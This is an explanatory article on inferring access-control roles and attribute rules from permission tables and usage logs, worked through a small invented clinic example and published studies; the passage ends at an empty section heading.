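# Mining access-control policies from logs, and what it shows about learning permissions from behavior

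## Access control and the idea of recovering a policy from records

Access control is the part of computer security that decides which users may perform which operations on which resources. A user can be a person or a program, a resource may be a file, a database record or a machine, and an operation may be reading, editing or deleting. The system checks each user's request against a policy and allows or refuses it. Policy mining does the reverse, using an algorithm to infer a set of roles or rules that would account for a table of existing permissions or a log of past requests.

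Researchers have worked on recovering access-control policies from records since about 2003, mainly because permissions in large organizations outgrow the documents that describe them. AI systems that learn what they may do from what people did or approved now raise the same problem. They also infer a general permission from past cases, and those cases alone do not determine how far the permission should extend.

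### The access matrix and its empty cells

A policy in its plainest form is a table with one row per user and one column per permission, where a permission is an operation on some resource. Lampson described this access matrix in 1971, according to Molloy (2010), in *Automatic Migration to Role-Based Access Control*, a doctoral thesis on role mining. Take an invented clinic with four employees and three permissions. Its computer system enforces this matrix:

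| User | Job | Read patient charts | Read invoices | Approve refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | head nurse | yes | yes | |
| Ben | nurse, new this month | | | |
| Carla | senior billing clerk | yes | yes | yes |
| Dev | billing clerk, formerly a nurse | yes | yes | |

Organizations can have thousands of users and tens of thousands of permissions, and most cells in the access matrix stay empty, so systems usually store only the filled ones. Access control lists store them by resource, recording which users may access each resource and how.

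An empty cell means the system refuses access, a rule called default deny. The classic argument for it comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which credits E. Glaser with suggesting the rule in 1965. Under default deny, a forgotten entry locks out a person who needs access, and that person complains. If the system instead allows everything that a list doesn't forbid, a forgotten entry gives access to someone who should be refused, and normal use may never reveal the mistake.

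Default deny does not help when an administrator grants access that should be denied. Few employees report that they have too much access, so surplus permissions stay, while missing ones get repaired within days. One would therefore expect the mistakes in a working system to shift toward surplus permissions over time.

Saltzer and Schroeder also gave the standard statement of least privilege, the principle that each user or program should get only the permissions its work needs. It limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a permission. Carla's access to patient charts violates the principle even if she never opens one.

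### Roles and attribute rules

Role-based access control (RBAC) spares administrators from maintaining a large matrix cell by cell. Instead, they assign users to roles, which are named bundles of permissions. In *Role-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) trace the idea to multi-user systems of the 1970s and describe a role as a job function with some authority and responsibility attached. They expected roles to change less often than the people assigned to them, because an organization's activities change more slowly than its staff.

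If 1,000 employees all need the same 50 permissions, direct assignment takes 50,000 entries, while a single role takes 1,050, one for each employee and one for each permission. RBAC also supports least privilege, since an administrator can give a role only the permissions its tasks require, and a user can activate a powerful role only when it is needed. But Sandhu and colleagues state that the model cannot enforce this principle. If an administrator puts too many permissions into a role, everyone who holds the role gets them.

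Attribute-based access control (ABAC) drops the fixed bundles and grants access by properties of the user, the resource and the situation. In *Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies*, Xu and Stoller (2013) build each rule from four parts: conditions on the user, conditions on the resource, a set of operations, and a constraint relating the user to the resource. One of their rules, which names no specific person or task, lets people who work on a project read and ask to work on any of its non-proprietary tasks for which they have all the required expertise.

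This makes attribute rules compact and lets them apply to users and resources that were not in the original table. A rule about nurses, for example, covers a new nurse from their first day at the clinic. Xu and Stoller warn that an overly general rule may match today's table perfectly but grant inappropriate permissions once new users or resources arrive.

### Intended, implemented, logged and mined

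The clinic has at least three policies, plus a log, and most of the difficulty in this field comes from the differences among them.

The *intended policy* is what the clinic wants to allow, whether or not anyone has written it down. Suppose the clinic wants to let nurses read charts and billing clerks read invoices. The head nurse should also be able to read invoices, so that she can check bills against treatments, and only the senior clerk should be able to approve refunds.

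The *implemented policy* is what the computer system currently allows, mistakes included. The matrix above shows this policy, which differs from the clinic's wishes in three cells. Ben cannot open charts because the administrator has not finished setting up his account. Dev can still open them because he kept the permission he had as a nurse. Carla can too, because she once helped scan old paper records and nobody withdrew her permission.

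The *access log* records each request with at least the user, resource, operation and time, and sometimes the decision. Over one month, the clinic's log shows Ana opening charts every day and one invoice at the end of the quarter. Carla reads invoices and approves refunds throughout the month. Dev also reads invoices throughout the month and opens one chart. Ben tries once to open a chart, and the system refuses.

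The *mined policy* is whatever an algorithm infers from such data. Suppose the algorithm works only from allowed requests, discards anything that happened just once, and looks for rules about departments. It might produce two rules: nursing staff may read charts, and billing staff may read invoices and approve refunds. These are the cells where the four now disagree:

| User and permission | Intended | Implemented | Log | Mined |
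|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, invoices | yes | yes | one request, allowed | no |
| Ben, charts | yes | no | one request, refused | yes |
| Carla, charts | no | yes | no request | no |
| Dev, charts | no | yes | one request, allowed | no |
| Dev, refunds | no | no | no request | yes |

In the cell for Dev's chart, the log marks the request as allowed, but it should have been denied. The log records what the implemented policy decided, and that policy had a mistake. *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining* (Cotrini Jimenez, 2019) uses a similar miniature organization and calls such an access privilege abuse, even when the employee had no bad intention and did not know about the restriction. So the log contains abuse that nobody intended and that no alarm would have caught.

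Ana's invoice request looks the same in the log as Dev's. Each is a single allowed request from someone outside the department concerned. The clinic wants Ana's request to be allowed but forbids Dev's. Without information besides the log, a miner will keep both or discard both, depending on how it treats rare events.

The refusal of Ben's request causes the opposite problem. Cotrini Jimenez describes policy miners as algorithms that reproduce the decisions in the log, including refusals. On the clinic's data, such a miner would tend to produce a policy that denies Ben access to charts, and the administrator's mistake would become part of the new policy as if it were deliberate.

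In *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs*, Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026) call logs a ground truth of the permissions actually granted. That is fair for at least the part of the implemented policy that people exercised, but not for the intended policy.

Some of the gap would remain even with a perfect log. Molloy adapts a hierarchy of policies from the work of Bishop and colleagues, with an "oracle policy" at the top that takes account of the user's purpose, which no system can know. If Ana opens a neighbour's chart out of curiosity, the log entry is identical to one she makes while treating the neighbour. Lower in the hierarchy, policies are limited by what the policy language can express. Plain RBAC cannot express the rule that bank tellers may open accounts only during business hours, so a role miner could not recover that rule however much data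 it had.

### Two ways to be wrong, and two ways to differ from the data

Xu and Stoller (2014), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, measure a mined policy by how it differs from the log. An *over-assignment* is a permission that the mined policy grants but the log does not show, and an *under-assignment* is a permission that the log shows but the mined policy does not grant. Neither is necessarily an error, because errors depend on the intended policy. A *wrong grant* is access that a policy allows but the intended policy forbids, and a *wrong denial* is access that a policy refuses but the intended policy allows.

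In set notation, let M be the permissions in the mined policy, L the permissions that appear in the log as allowed, and I the intended permissions. Writing A \ B for whatever is in A and missing from B:

- over-assignments = M \ L
- under-assignments = L \ M
- wrong grants = M \ I
- wrong denials = I \ M

The clinic's mined policy has two over-assignments. Ben's access to charts is correct, since he is a nurse and the log lacks an allowed request from him only because his account was unfinished. Dev's permission to approve refunds is wrong. The rule extended it to him from Carla, who happens to work in the same department. The count of over-assignments does not distinguish the corrected error from the new one.

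The under-assignments also include both a correct change and an error. Dropping Dev's access to charts was right, but dropping Ana's access to invoices wrongly denies her access she will need at the end of next quarter.

A policy that copied the log exactly would have no over-assignments or under-assignments. But it would wrongly let Dev read charts and wrongly keep Ben from reading them, which is as many errors as the mined policy has. A miner can compute M \ L and L \ M from its input, but it cannot compute M \ I or I \ M because its input does not include I.

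Xu and Stoller therefore accept some differences between the policy and the log. A log gives only a lower bound on the permissions people hold, so a useful policy must grant some that the log does not show, "but not too many". They also tolerate under-assignments because a log may contain noise, by which they mean uses of permissions that the organization should not have granted. Real logs leave much more room for error than the clinic's, which has at least one request in seven of its twelve cells. In the companies that Cotrini Jimenez studied, logs covered less than 10% of possible requests.

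Terminology varies across the literature. In their 2013 paper, Xu and Stoller use "over-assignment" for a permission that a user holds but should not, called a wrong grant above. A year later, they use it for a permission missing from the log. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which meaning applies.

### Why organizations mine policies

Permissions tend to accumulate because granting one solves an immediate problem and removing one usually doesn't. An employee who changes jobs may need access to invoices that day, but nobody is held up if they keep their old access to charts. Xu and Stoller identify this incomplete revocation after job changes as a frequent source of wrong grants. Kumar and colleagues call the long-run result policy drift, in which permissions in older systems evolve semi-autonomously for years until the original documents are obsolete or incomplete. Sometimes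 there is no table of permissions to consult, because the policy is written into an application's code or no computer enforces it. A log kept for accounting or auditing may then be the best remaining evidence of the policy.

Writing a new policy by hand is expensive, and the result can still be poor. Molloy cites a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that found that building the roles and assignments was the most expensive part of moving to RBAC. One company in Molloy's account had 486 permissions and ended up with 489 roles, practically one per permission, which defeats the purpose of having roles.

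Carla's unused access to charts does no harm while she is the only person using her account, but an intruder who takes over the account gets the charts too. Cotrini Jimenez proposes comparing a mined policy with the implemented one to find permissions that users hold but rarely exercise. This works in Carla's case, because the mined policy drops a permission that she should never have kept. To argue that the problem is urgent, the thesis cites a 2018 Verizon finding that 54% of healthcare data breaches involved insiders. The figure shows that insiders matter, but not how many of those breaches a tighter policy would have stopped, since some insiders presumably misused access that their jobs required.

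Disuse is also weak evidence that a permission is unnecessary, because least privilege depends on what a job needs, while a log records only what a person did during some window of time. If the clinic had kept its log for only the first month of the quarter, Ana's access to invoices would have looked as unused as Carla's access to charts.

### From role engineering to mining logs

*Role Engineering* (Coyne, 1996) proposed the first answer to the problem, a manual procedure for defining roles by studying what people do. The analyst collects activities as verb-object pairs, such as "authorize payment", and groups those that one person would perform. Each group gets a noun as its name and a short description. The analyst then removes duplicates, finds the smallest set of permissions that each role needs, and simulates the users' work to see whether the roles suffice. Constraints and role hierarchies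 are added afterwards. The procedure includes least privilege, and it also takes account of the intended policy, because the analyst is supposed to capture the organization's business rules. Its drawback is the amount of human labour it requires.

Kuhlmann, Shohat and Schimpf (2003) reversed the procedure in *Role mining*. Their large customers already had access rights in production systems and wanted to move to RBAC, so the three used established data-mining techniques to look for patterns in those rights and derived roles from them. Molloy credits them with the term "role mining". The new approach was much cheaper, and it based roles on what the system currently allowed rather than on what the work required. Dozens of papers on role mining followed, and in 2013 Xu and Stoller put the market for such tools at about $70 million and growing rapidly.

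Molloy, Park and Chari proposed mining roles from usage logs instead of tables of permissions. In 2013, Xu and Stoller introduced an algorithm that derived attribute rules, rather than roles, from access control lists. In 2014 they combined the two changes and mined attribute rules from logs, with what they believed was the first algorithm for that problem. Without noise detection, the 2013 algorithm had to produce rules that granted exactly what the lists granted, so it could reject any rule that granted more. This test isn't possible with a log, so the algorithm has to weigh how much access to grant beyond what people have been seen using.

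## Mining roles from tables of users and permissions

Most role miners work from the full table of users and their current permissions, which is an easier input than a log. The table has no gaps, although some entries may be mistakes. Role mining replaces it with two tables, one assigning users to roles and the other assigning permissions to roles.

### Splitting one matrix into two

Suppose the clinic now tracks five permissions instead of three. The administrator has finished setting up Ben's account and withdrawn Carla's access to patient charts, but Dev still has the access he kept from his time as a nurse. In this matrix, a 1 marks a permission that the user holds:

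| User | Read charts | Order tests | Read invoices | Print invoices | Approve refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Call this matrix X. The aim is to find a user-role matrix Z and a role-permission matrix U, also made of 0s and 1s, whose Boolean product gives X back:

X = Z ⊗ U, where X(i, d) = 1 if some role k has Z(i, k) = 1 and U(k, d) = 1

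A user has a permission if at least one of their roles contains it. The Boolean product records only whether any of the user's roles contains the permission, whereas ordinary matrix multiplication would count how many do.

A manager would probably describe this clinic with four roles: nursing (charts and tests), billing (reading and printing invoices), refunds, and a special role for Dev's chart access. Three are enough:

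| Role | Read charts | Order tests | Read invoices | Print invoices | Approve refunds | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ana, Ben |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Ana, Dev |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Carla |

The five permission columns make up U, and the last column holds the same information as Z. Ana has roles 1 and 2, which together give her the four permissions in her row.

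Two roles would not be enough, because Ben's permission to order tests, Dev's to read invoices and Carla's to approve refunds must each come from a different role. If one role supplied any two of these, both people would have both permissions. Depending on the pair, Ben could then read invoices, Ben could approve refunds, or Dev could approve refunds, and X has a 0 in each of those places.

The three roles above are also the only three that reproduce the matrix exactly, but no job at the clinic calls for role 2. It exists because of Dev's leftover access, and the solution also assigns it to Ana. If the administrator removed that one entry from the matrix, the roles nursing, billing and refunds would be a smallest solution.

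### Exact and approximate versions

Vaidya, Atluri and Guo (2007), in *The Role Mining Problem*, gave the task its formal definition, along with two versions that tolerate mismatches:

- *Exact:* find the smallest number of roles k for which Z ⊗ U equals X.
- *Within δ:* find the smallest k for which Z ⊗ U differs from X in at most δ cells.
- *Least noise:* for a fixed k, find the Z and U that differ from X in the fewest cells.

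They showed that all three are NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance quickly. Molloy's own hardness proof, for a broader family of cost measures, shows one source of the difficulty. If the roles already exist and one user needs every permission in the system, finding the fewest roles that together supply them is the set cover problem, a classic hard problem. The proof encodes set cover as a role mining task. Real tables are often easier than the worst case. A group at HP Labs, whose work Molloy describes, found exact minimum solutions quickly in practice by first simplifying the table.

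The argument for tolerating mismatches is that the table contains mistakes. *Role Mining in the Presence of Noise* argues that roles which reproduce those mistakes make matters worse, and that the δ version is always the better formulation when noise is present. On the clinic's matrix, though, the tolerance alone doesn't help. With δ = 1, the minimum is still three roles, and both the odd set above and the sensible set that drops Dev's chart access reach it. The least-noise version with k = 3 selects the odd set because it has no mismatches.

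With k = 2, the best possible result is two mismatches. The nursing and billing roles achieve this. Under them, Dev loses access to charts, and Carla loses access to refunds. One of these changes is right and the other is wrong. Another pair of roles also gives two mismatches, leaving Dev's permissions unchanged but replacing Carla's access to refunds with access to charts.

Molloy objects that an administrator would have to know δ in advance, and that even then the δ mismatches may not be the real errors. Counting mismatches also treats every permission as equally sensitive.

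### Building roles from blocks

*Mining roles with semantic meanings* (2008) proposed a different starting point, formal concept analysis, which is a mathematical method for finding groupings in a table of objects and their properties. Applied to users and permissions, it looks for maximal blocks of 1s. A block is a set of users and a set of permissions where every user holds every permission, and it is maximal if adding another user or permission would bring in a 0. The clinic's matrix has six, leaving out two trivial ones that have no users or no permissions:

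| Permissions in the block | Users |
|---|---|
| charts, tests, read and print invoices | Ana |
| charts, tests | Ana, Ben |
| charts, read and print invoices | Ana, Dev |
| read and print invoices, refunds | Carla |
| read and print invoices | Ana, Carla, Dev |
| charts | Ana, Ben, Dev |

Molloy proves that there is always a smallest exact role set made up only of maximal blocks. Any role can be expanded into a maximal block without giving anyone a permission they lack, so a miner can consider only these blocks and still find a smallest set.

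The blocks also form a hierarchy, in which a larger set of permissions inherits from the smaller sets inside it. Each user then needs only one assignment, to their largest block, and each permission needs only one, to the smallest block that contains it. The resulting set of roles works, but it is usually far too big. HierarchicalMiner, the algorithm in Molloy's thesis, prunes it by deleting or rearranging roles whenever this lowers the weighted structural complexity, which is a weighted count of roles, assignments and inheritance links. The administrator chooses the weights.

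Let each role cost 2, each permission granted directly to a user outside any role also cost 2, and everything else cost 1. The clinic's full hierarchy has six roles, four user assignments, five permission assignments and six inheritance links, for a total of 27. Pruning could then go like this:

1. Ana's four-permission block adds nothing to what it inherits. The algorithm deletes it and assigns Ana to the two blocks directly below. The total falls to 24.
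2. The block of charts and invoices also adds nothing of its own. Dev moves to the charts block and the invoices block, and Ana moves to the invoices block. She keeps charts through the block she shares with Ben. The total is now 21.
3. Only Dev still has a direct assignment to the charts block. The algorithm deletes it, puts charts into the block with tests, and gives Dev chart access as a direct permission, for a total of 19.
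4. The refunds block has only Carla. She moves to the invoices block and gets refunds as a direct permission, and the total reaches 17.

Any further deletion would raise the cost. The remaining policy has a nursing role and a billing role, both of which the staff would recognize, plus two direct permissions, Dev's for charts and Carla's for refunds. Molloy suggests treating these leftover permissions as noise, either incorrect or unsuited to roles, and allows for discarding them. Here, Dev's is a mistake, and Carla's is for a duty that the clinic gives only to its senior clerk.

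The algorithm is greedy, so its result depends on the order of deletions. If it had deleted the charts block first, then Ana's block, then the invoices block, every step would still have lowered the total, but it would have stopped at 19, with the same three odd roles as before. Molloy's example with ten users and twelve permissions shows a similar gap on a smaller scale. HierarchicalMiner reached a total of 38, compared with 40 for the original roles and 36 for the best possible set.

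### Small role sets and real jobs

On seven test tables, with equal weights and direct permissions allowed, HierarchicalMiner produced the lowest total cost of the algorithms that Molloy compared. It did poorly at minimizing the number of roles, but that number can be a misleading target. One table, from firewalls that gave outside users access to HP's systems, had 35 users and 3,046 permissions. The algorithms that found the fewest roles needed 34, while HierarchicalMiner needed about 106. But 34 roles for 35 users is nearly one role per person, which is little different from listing each user's permissions separately.

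A table of users and permissions doesn't show which job a role is for. An administrator deciding whether to give a new clerk role 2 needs a description of the role's intended users, and attributes such as department or job title can provide one. Molloy's AttributeMiner takes candidate sets of permissions and looks for the shortest combinations of attributes whose holders all have those permissions. It then picks roles greedily by how many table entries not yet covered each one would cover, relative to the complexity it adds. Anyone who matches the attributes of such a role gets it automatically.

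Molloy tested role-mining algorithms on a simulated university with 493 users and 56 permissions. The original roles had a complexity score of 875, which HierarchicalMiner reduced to 600 and AttributeMiner to 273. AttributeMiner's score was lower mostly because four roles defined by attributes, such as "undergraduate" with 300 members, replaced hundreds of individual assignments. The researchers had generated the data from a template of roles and then added attributes that fit it, so a real personnel database would probably give less tidy results.

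Short definitions can also turn into the overly general rules that Xu and Stoller warn about. If everyone in the New York branch happens to be a regular employee, the thesis treats "New York" as the more general definition of their role and drops "regular employee" as redundant. A contractor who later joins the branch would then get the role, which the longer definition would have prevented.

### Roles as hidden causes

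In *Role Mining with Probabilistic Models*, Frank, Buhmann and Basin (2018) argue that role mining has mostly solved the wrong problem. They say that finding the fewest roles for a given mismatch with the table, or the smallest mismatch for a given number of roles, is data compression, and that in practice nobody knows either number beforehand. They instead assume that a real set of roles produced the table, along with an unknown number of exceptions, and look for the roles most likely to have produced it.

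In their model, each role k has a probability β(k, d) of lacking permission d. A user lacks a permission only if all their roles lack it, so these probabilities multiply:

P(user i lacks d) = the product of β(k, d) over all roles k that user i has

If the nursing role fails to grant access to invoices with probability 0.98 and the billing role fails to grant it with probability 0.05, someone like Ana who has both roles lacks access with probability 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049.

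The model then adds noise. With probability ε, a cell ignores the roles and takes its value from a coin that lands on 1 with probability r:

P(user i holds d) = ε · r + (1 − ε) · P(the roles of user i grant d)

With ε = 0.1, r = 0.5 and a 2% chance that the billing role includes charts, the noise term contributes 0.05 to the probability of Dev's chart access and the role term contributes 0.018. Noise therefore accounts for about 74% of the total. An exact method must give Dev a role that includes charts, but this model can treat his access as an exception.

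To fit the model, the algorithm alternates between estimating each user's combination of roles and re-estimating the roles and the noise. It starts with uncertain assignments and gradually pushes them toward 0 or 1, which helps it avoid poor solutions but doesn't guarantee the best one. *Multi-Assignment Clustering for Boolean Data* (Streich, Frank and colleagues, 2009) introduced this version, called MAC, in which users can have several roles. Frank and colleagues compare it with the disjoint decomposition model (DDM), which gives each user a single role, puts each permission in a single group, and infers the number of roles from the data.

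They measured success by how well the roles predict permissions for people the algorithm has not seen. They mined roles from 80% of the users, then gave each remaining user the roles of the most similar user in the first group. The error is the share of cells where the resulting permissions differ from the real ones. They repeated this with five random splits on six public tables from HP Labs and got the median errors below. DBPS is a greedy method that builds a pool of candidate roles and picks from it one by one to fit the table. The column of filled cells comes from Molloy's thesis, which does not include the customer table.

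| Table | Users × permissions | Filled cells | MAC error | DDM error | DBPS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 10,021 × 277 | – | 2.40% | 1.90% | 2.54% |
| Americas | 3,477 × 1,587 | 1.9% | 1.03% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Firewall 1 | 365 × 709 | 12.3% | 4.57% | 4.52% | 13.6% |
| Firewall 2 | 325 × 590 | 19.0% | 3.40% | 11.28% | 19.5% |
| Domino | 79 × 231 | 4.0% | 1.73% | 1.70% | 2.3% |
| EMEA | 35 × 3,046 | 6.8% | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.3% |

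Frank and colleagues conclude that their models generalize well on a wide variety of data while other methods are fragile. The two firewall tables support this for MAC, which was never far behind the best method. DDM did much worse than MAC on the second firewall table.

The errors look less impressive next to the share of filled cells, because a policy that gave new users no permissions would have an error about equal to that share. The greedy method did no better than this empty policy on either firewall table, and no method beat it on EMEA, though a test group of seven people is too small to show much. On the Americas table, an error of 1% means about 16 wrong cells for each new user, when the average user has about 30 permissions. On the customer table, DDM had the lowest error with an average of fewer than five roles for 10,021 users, against 187 roles for MAC. When most cells are empty,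 a miner can score well by granting very little. The measure also counts a wrong grant the same as a missing permission.

Streich and colleagues had tested MAC earlier on data from a bank with 4,900 users and 1,300 permissions, mining roles from 2,000 of the users. On the original data, MAC was competitive with the alternatives. When they made the table more complex and replaced 33% of its entries with random bits, MAC clearly outperformed the other methods at predicting the uncorrupted permissions of new users. This is strong evidence that MAC is robust to the noise it assumes, where each cell goes wrong independently. Leftover permissions are probably less random. If ten nurses moved to billing and all kept their chart access, the pattern would look like a role.

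User attributes also help with mining roles, if they are the right ones. In a company table of the same size as the bank's, Frank and colleagues found that knowing a user's organizational unit removed 87.8% of the uncertainty about an average permission. The job code removed only 49.7%, although they had expected it to be highly relevant. They ignored attribute values with fewer than ten users, because a value that belongs to one person appears to explain that person's permissions perfectly. Molloy saw this effect in another company's data, where the attribute that seemed most informative was the employee's last name. When Frank and colleagues rewarded their model for giving similar roles to people in the same unit, the roles became much easier to predict from the unit, with almost no increase in error up to a point. A stronger reward raised the error without making the roles much more predictable.

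### Roles from usage logs

A permission table records the same 1 for Dev's old access to charts and for his access to the invoices he reads every day. A usage log can show that he uses one more often than the other, and Molloy, Park and Chari (2012) mined roles from such logs in *Generative models for access control policies*. Their patent application, *Role Mining With User Attribution Using Generative Models* (Chari, Molloy and Park, 2012), names two techniques developed for finding topics in text, latent Dirichlet allocation and author-topic models.

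Latent Dirichlet allocation treats a document as a mixture of topics, and a topic as a set of probabilities for words. In role mining, a user takes the place of the document, a permission the place of the word and a role the place of the topic. Let θ(u, k) be the share of user u's activity that belongs to role k, and φ(k, p) the share of role k's activity that uses permission p. Then:

P(the next action of user u uses p) = the sum of θ(u, k) · φ(k, p) over all roles k

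An author-topic model links a text's topics to its authors. In role mining, user attributes can take the place of authors, which also gives the roles a description.

If Dev reads invoices 300 times in a quarter and opens one chart, charts make up about 0.3% of his activity and barely affect the roles. Ana's single invoice request barely affects them either, although she needs that access. An access system must also either allow or deny each request, so somebody has to choose a cut-off below which a permission is left out of a role.

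### The long tail

Rare permissions are a problem even when the table is complete. Molloy analyzed the table of a large unnamed company with over 3,000 users and over 3,000 permissions. Its roughly 72,000 assignments fill only 0.74% of the cells. More than 2,000 of the permissions belong to fewer than ten users each, more than 1,200 to fewer than five, and 409 to a single user.

If the roles must reproduce the table exactly, a permission with one holder can only go into a role with one member, because anyone else in the role would gain the permission. So every employee who holds one of those 409 permissions needs a role of their own. Permissions with two, three or four holders need roles almost as small. A few large roles cover most of the table, and each further role covers less. Professional role engineers speak of an 80–20 rule, under which roles should cover about 80% of the assignments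 and the rest should stay as exceptions.

The exceptions still need review, and rarity is a poor guide to which of them are wrong. Molloy's thesis distinguishes exceptions from errors by what the administrator intended, which the table does not record. The thesis also proposes treating rare permissions as more sensitive when deciding which entries to correct. That is plausible at the clinic, where only Carla can approve refunds, but it also holds her permission to a stricter test, which makes it easier to remove by mistake.

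## Mining attribute rules from access logs

Some of the permissions that a role miner can cover only with tiny roles follow a simple pattern. For example, if employees may edit only their own expense reports, an exact role miner needs one role per employee, but a single attribute rule can say that a user may edit an expense report if they own it. One rule is enough because it compares the user with the resource, whereas a role is a fixed set of permissions.

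### What a rule can express

The log miner that Xu and Stoller published in 2014 builds rules of this type. One of them, from a university policy, has these parts:

- *User condition:* none
- *Resource condition:* the resource is a gradebook
- *Operations:* add a score, read a score
- *Constraint:* the courses the user teaches include the gradebook's course

A user or resource condition lists acceptable values, such as "position is faculty or student". Some attributes have one value, like position, and others have a set, like the courses a person teaches. A constraint can require the user's value to equal the resource's value, the user's set to contain the resource's value, or the user's set to contain every value in the resource's set. The rule language has no negation or numerical comparisons, so it cannot express "everyone except trainees" or "invoices below 1,000 dollars".

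The system allows a request if at least one rule matches it and refuses it otherwise. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, point out that mined policies therefore never abstain. If the log has no information about some group of requests and no rule matches them, the policy refuses them just as it refuses requests the organization forbids.

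### From a log entry to a policy

The miner needs the log and the attributes of all users and resources. It ignores the order of the entries and reduces the log to a set of permissions that people have used, with the frequency of each. Every entry counts as a permission in use, because the input has no refusals. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. *Pick a seed.* Choose a logged permission that no candidate rule covers yet, and list every constraint that holds between its user and its resource.
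2. *Build specific rules.* Write one rule for all users who performed the same operation on the same resource and satisfy the same constraints. Write another for everything that the seed's user did to that resource. Both rules spell out the attribute values of their users and the resource, and name individual users only if nothing else singles them out.
3. *Generalize.* Replace specific values with constraints. "Teaches cs601" and "gradebook of cs601" become "teaches the gradebook's course". Try the possible combinations, keep the version with the highest quality score, and return to step 1 until the candidates cover the whole log.
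4. *Merge.* Combine pairs of rules that have the same constraints by pooling their values and operations, if this improves the policy as a whole.
5. *Simplify.* Drop conditions, constraints and values that a rule can do without. Alternate between merging and simplifying until nothing changes.
6. *Select.* Move the highest-scoring candidate into the final policy, rescore the others by what they would still add, and continue until the policy covers every logged permission.

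Simplifying is the riskiest step, because each condition it removes widens a rule. An administrator can therefore mark attributes that the algorithm must never drop. If "regular employee" is not marked, a miner could make the same mistake as in the New York branch.

### The quality score

The score that steers these choices is:

Q = (N / S) × (1 − w × E / G)

- N is the number of logged permissions that the rule grants and the policy does not yet cover.
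- S is the size of the rule, a weighted count of its values, operations and constraints.
- G is the number of permissions the rule grants in total.
- E is the number of those that the log does not show, its over-assignments.
- w is the penalty for over-assignments, which the administrator chooses.

N / S is higher for short rules that cover much of the log. The other factor lowers the score according to the share of the rule's permissions that are missing from the log. With w = 2, a rule loses half its score if a quarter of its permissions are missing, and scores below zero if more than half are.

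The right penalty w depends on the fraction of the real policy that appears in the log, which Xu and Stoller call the log's completeness, c. In their experiments, they set w = 5c − 1.5. The penalty is 3.5 for a complete log and 1.5 for one with 60% of the permissions. Below 30% it turns negative, so the formula would reward over-assignments. An administrator with a real log has to guess c, but a rough guess may be enough. When the true completeness was 80%, guesses between 70% and 90% changed the similarity between the mined and original policies by at most 0.04.

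### The gradebook example

Xu and Stoller illustrate the algorithm with a log of three entries about the gradebook for the course cs601. In the first two, a professor adds a score and reads a score. In the third, a student who is the course's teaching assistant adds a score. Both people belong to the computer science department and have cs601 among the courses they teach.

The professor's first entry is the seed. Two constraints hold between the professor and the gradebook: they have the same department, and the professor teaches the gradebook's course. Generalizing gives two candidates, both of which include these constraints:

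| Candidate | User condition | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Adding rule | position is faculty or student | add |
| Faculty rule | position is faculty | add, read |

Merging the rules would produce one that lets faculty and students add and read scores. The algorithm rejects it because the log has no record of the teaching assistant reading a score. It then drops the conditions on position and matching departments from the faculty rule, leaving "anyone who teaches the gradebook's course may add and read scores". This makes the rule for adding scores redundant. The result is the same rule that was used to generate the log, so it correctly lets the teaching assistant read scores.

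But the algorithm has just rejected the merged rule because of that same permission. Xu and Stoller say in their introduction that a log miner must consider rules with over-assignments, which their earlier algorithm discarded. Their pseudocode allows such rules only during generalization, where the score penalizes them. During merging and simplification, it discards every rule with an over-assignment. If the algorithm followed the pseudocode strictly, the faculty rule would keep its position condition, and the teaching assistant could enter scores but not read them.

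The score favors different rules at different values of w, so it does not settle the matter either. Suppose the professor and the assistant are the only people who teach cs601, and each element of a rule counts as 1. With the position condition, the faculty rule has size 5 and grants two logged permissions, so it scores 0.40. Without it, the rule has size 4 and grants three logged permissions and one unlogged one, so it scores 3/4 × (1 − w/4). At w = 1.5, the setting for a log that is 60% complete, the broader rule scores higher, at 0.47. But this log shows three of the original rule's four permissions, and at w = 2.25, the setting for 75%, the broader rule scores lower, at 0.33.

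A university that forbids teaching assistants to read scores could have produced the same three log entries. Xu and Stoller can tell that the broader rule is correct only because they wrote the original policy.

### Accuracy as the log thins out

They tested the miner on policies they wrote for a university, a hospital, project management and an online video service. The video policy has six rules and the others have about ten each. A program generated logs from these policies and from random policies with 20 rules. In most of the tests, the most common rule was used 25 times as often as the rarest, so the permissions missing from an incomplete log tended to be the rarely used ones. They compared each mined policy with the original by dividing the number of permissions that both grant by the number that at least one grants.

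With complete logs, the miner recovered all four handwritten policies exactly and reached a similarity of 0.99 on the random ones. Similarity stayed above 0.94 for logs at least 80% complete and above 0.85 for logs at least 60% complete. At 60% completeness, similarity averaged 0.95, compared with 0.60 for a policy that only copied the log. Wrong grants made up less than 3% of the mined permissions at every completeness level from 60% up. Missing permissions were more common, which Xu and Stoller consider the better kind of error.

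They also tried two existing techniques. Progol, a general program for learning logical rules from examples, reached a similarity of only 0.37 on the hospital and project policies, even with complete logs. An author-topic model like the one used for role mining stayed below 0.6 because its rules applied only to single wards or projects.

These tests favour the miner, because the original policies use its rule language and it has all the attributes it needs. Xu and Stoller treat logs below 90% completeness as a severe stress test, but they have little support for that figure. They infer it from the role-mining work of Molloy and colleagues, who were satisfied with policies that granted at most 0.52% more than their logs recorded. That could mean the logs were nearly complete, or just that Molloy's miner hardly generalized.

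A log's completeness also depends on how many requests the policy allows. If a policy allows 8% of all possible requests, a log containing 7% of all possible requests may show seven-eighths of the policy. The figure of less than 10% from real companies is therefore not enough to determine how complete their logs were.

Researchers still use these policies as test cases. *ABAC Lab* (2025), a platform for comparing policy-mining tools, adopted both the datasets and the rule language, which it describes as more expressive than the languages used in other mining studies.

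### Clusters of log entries

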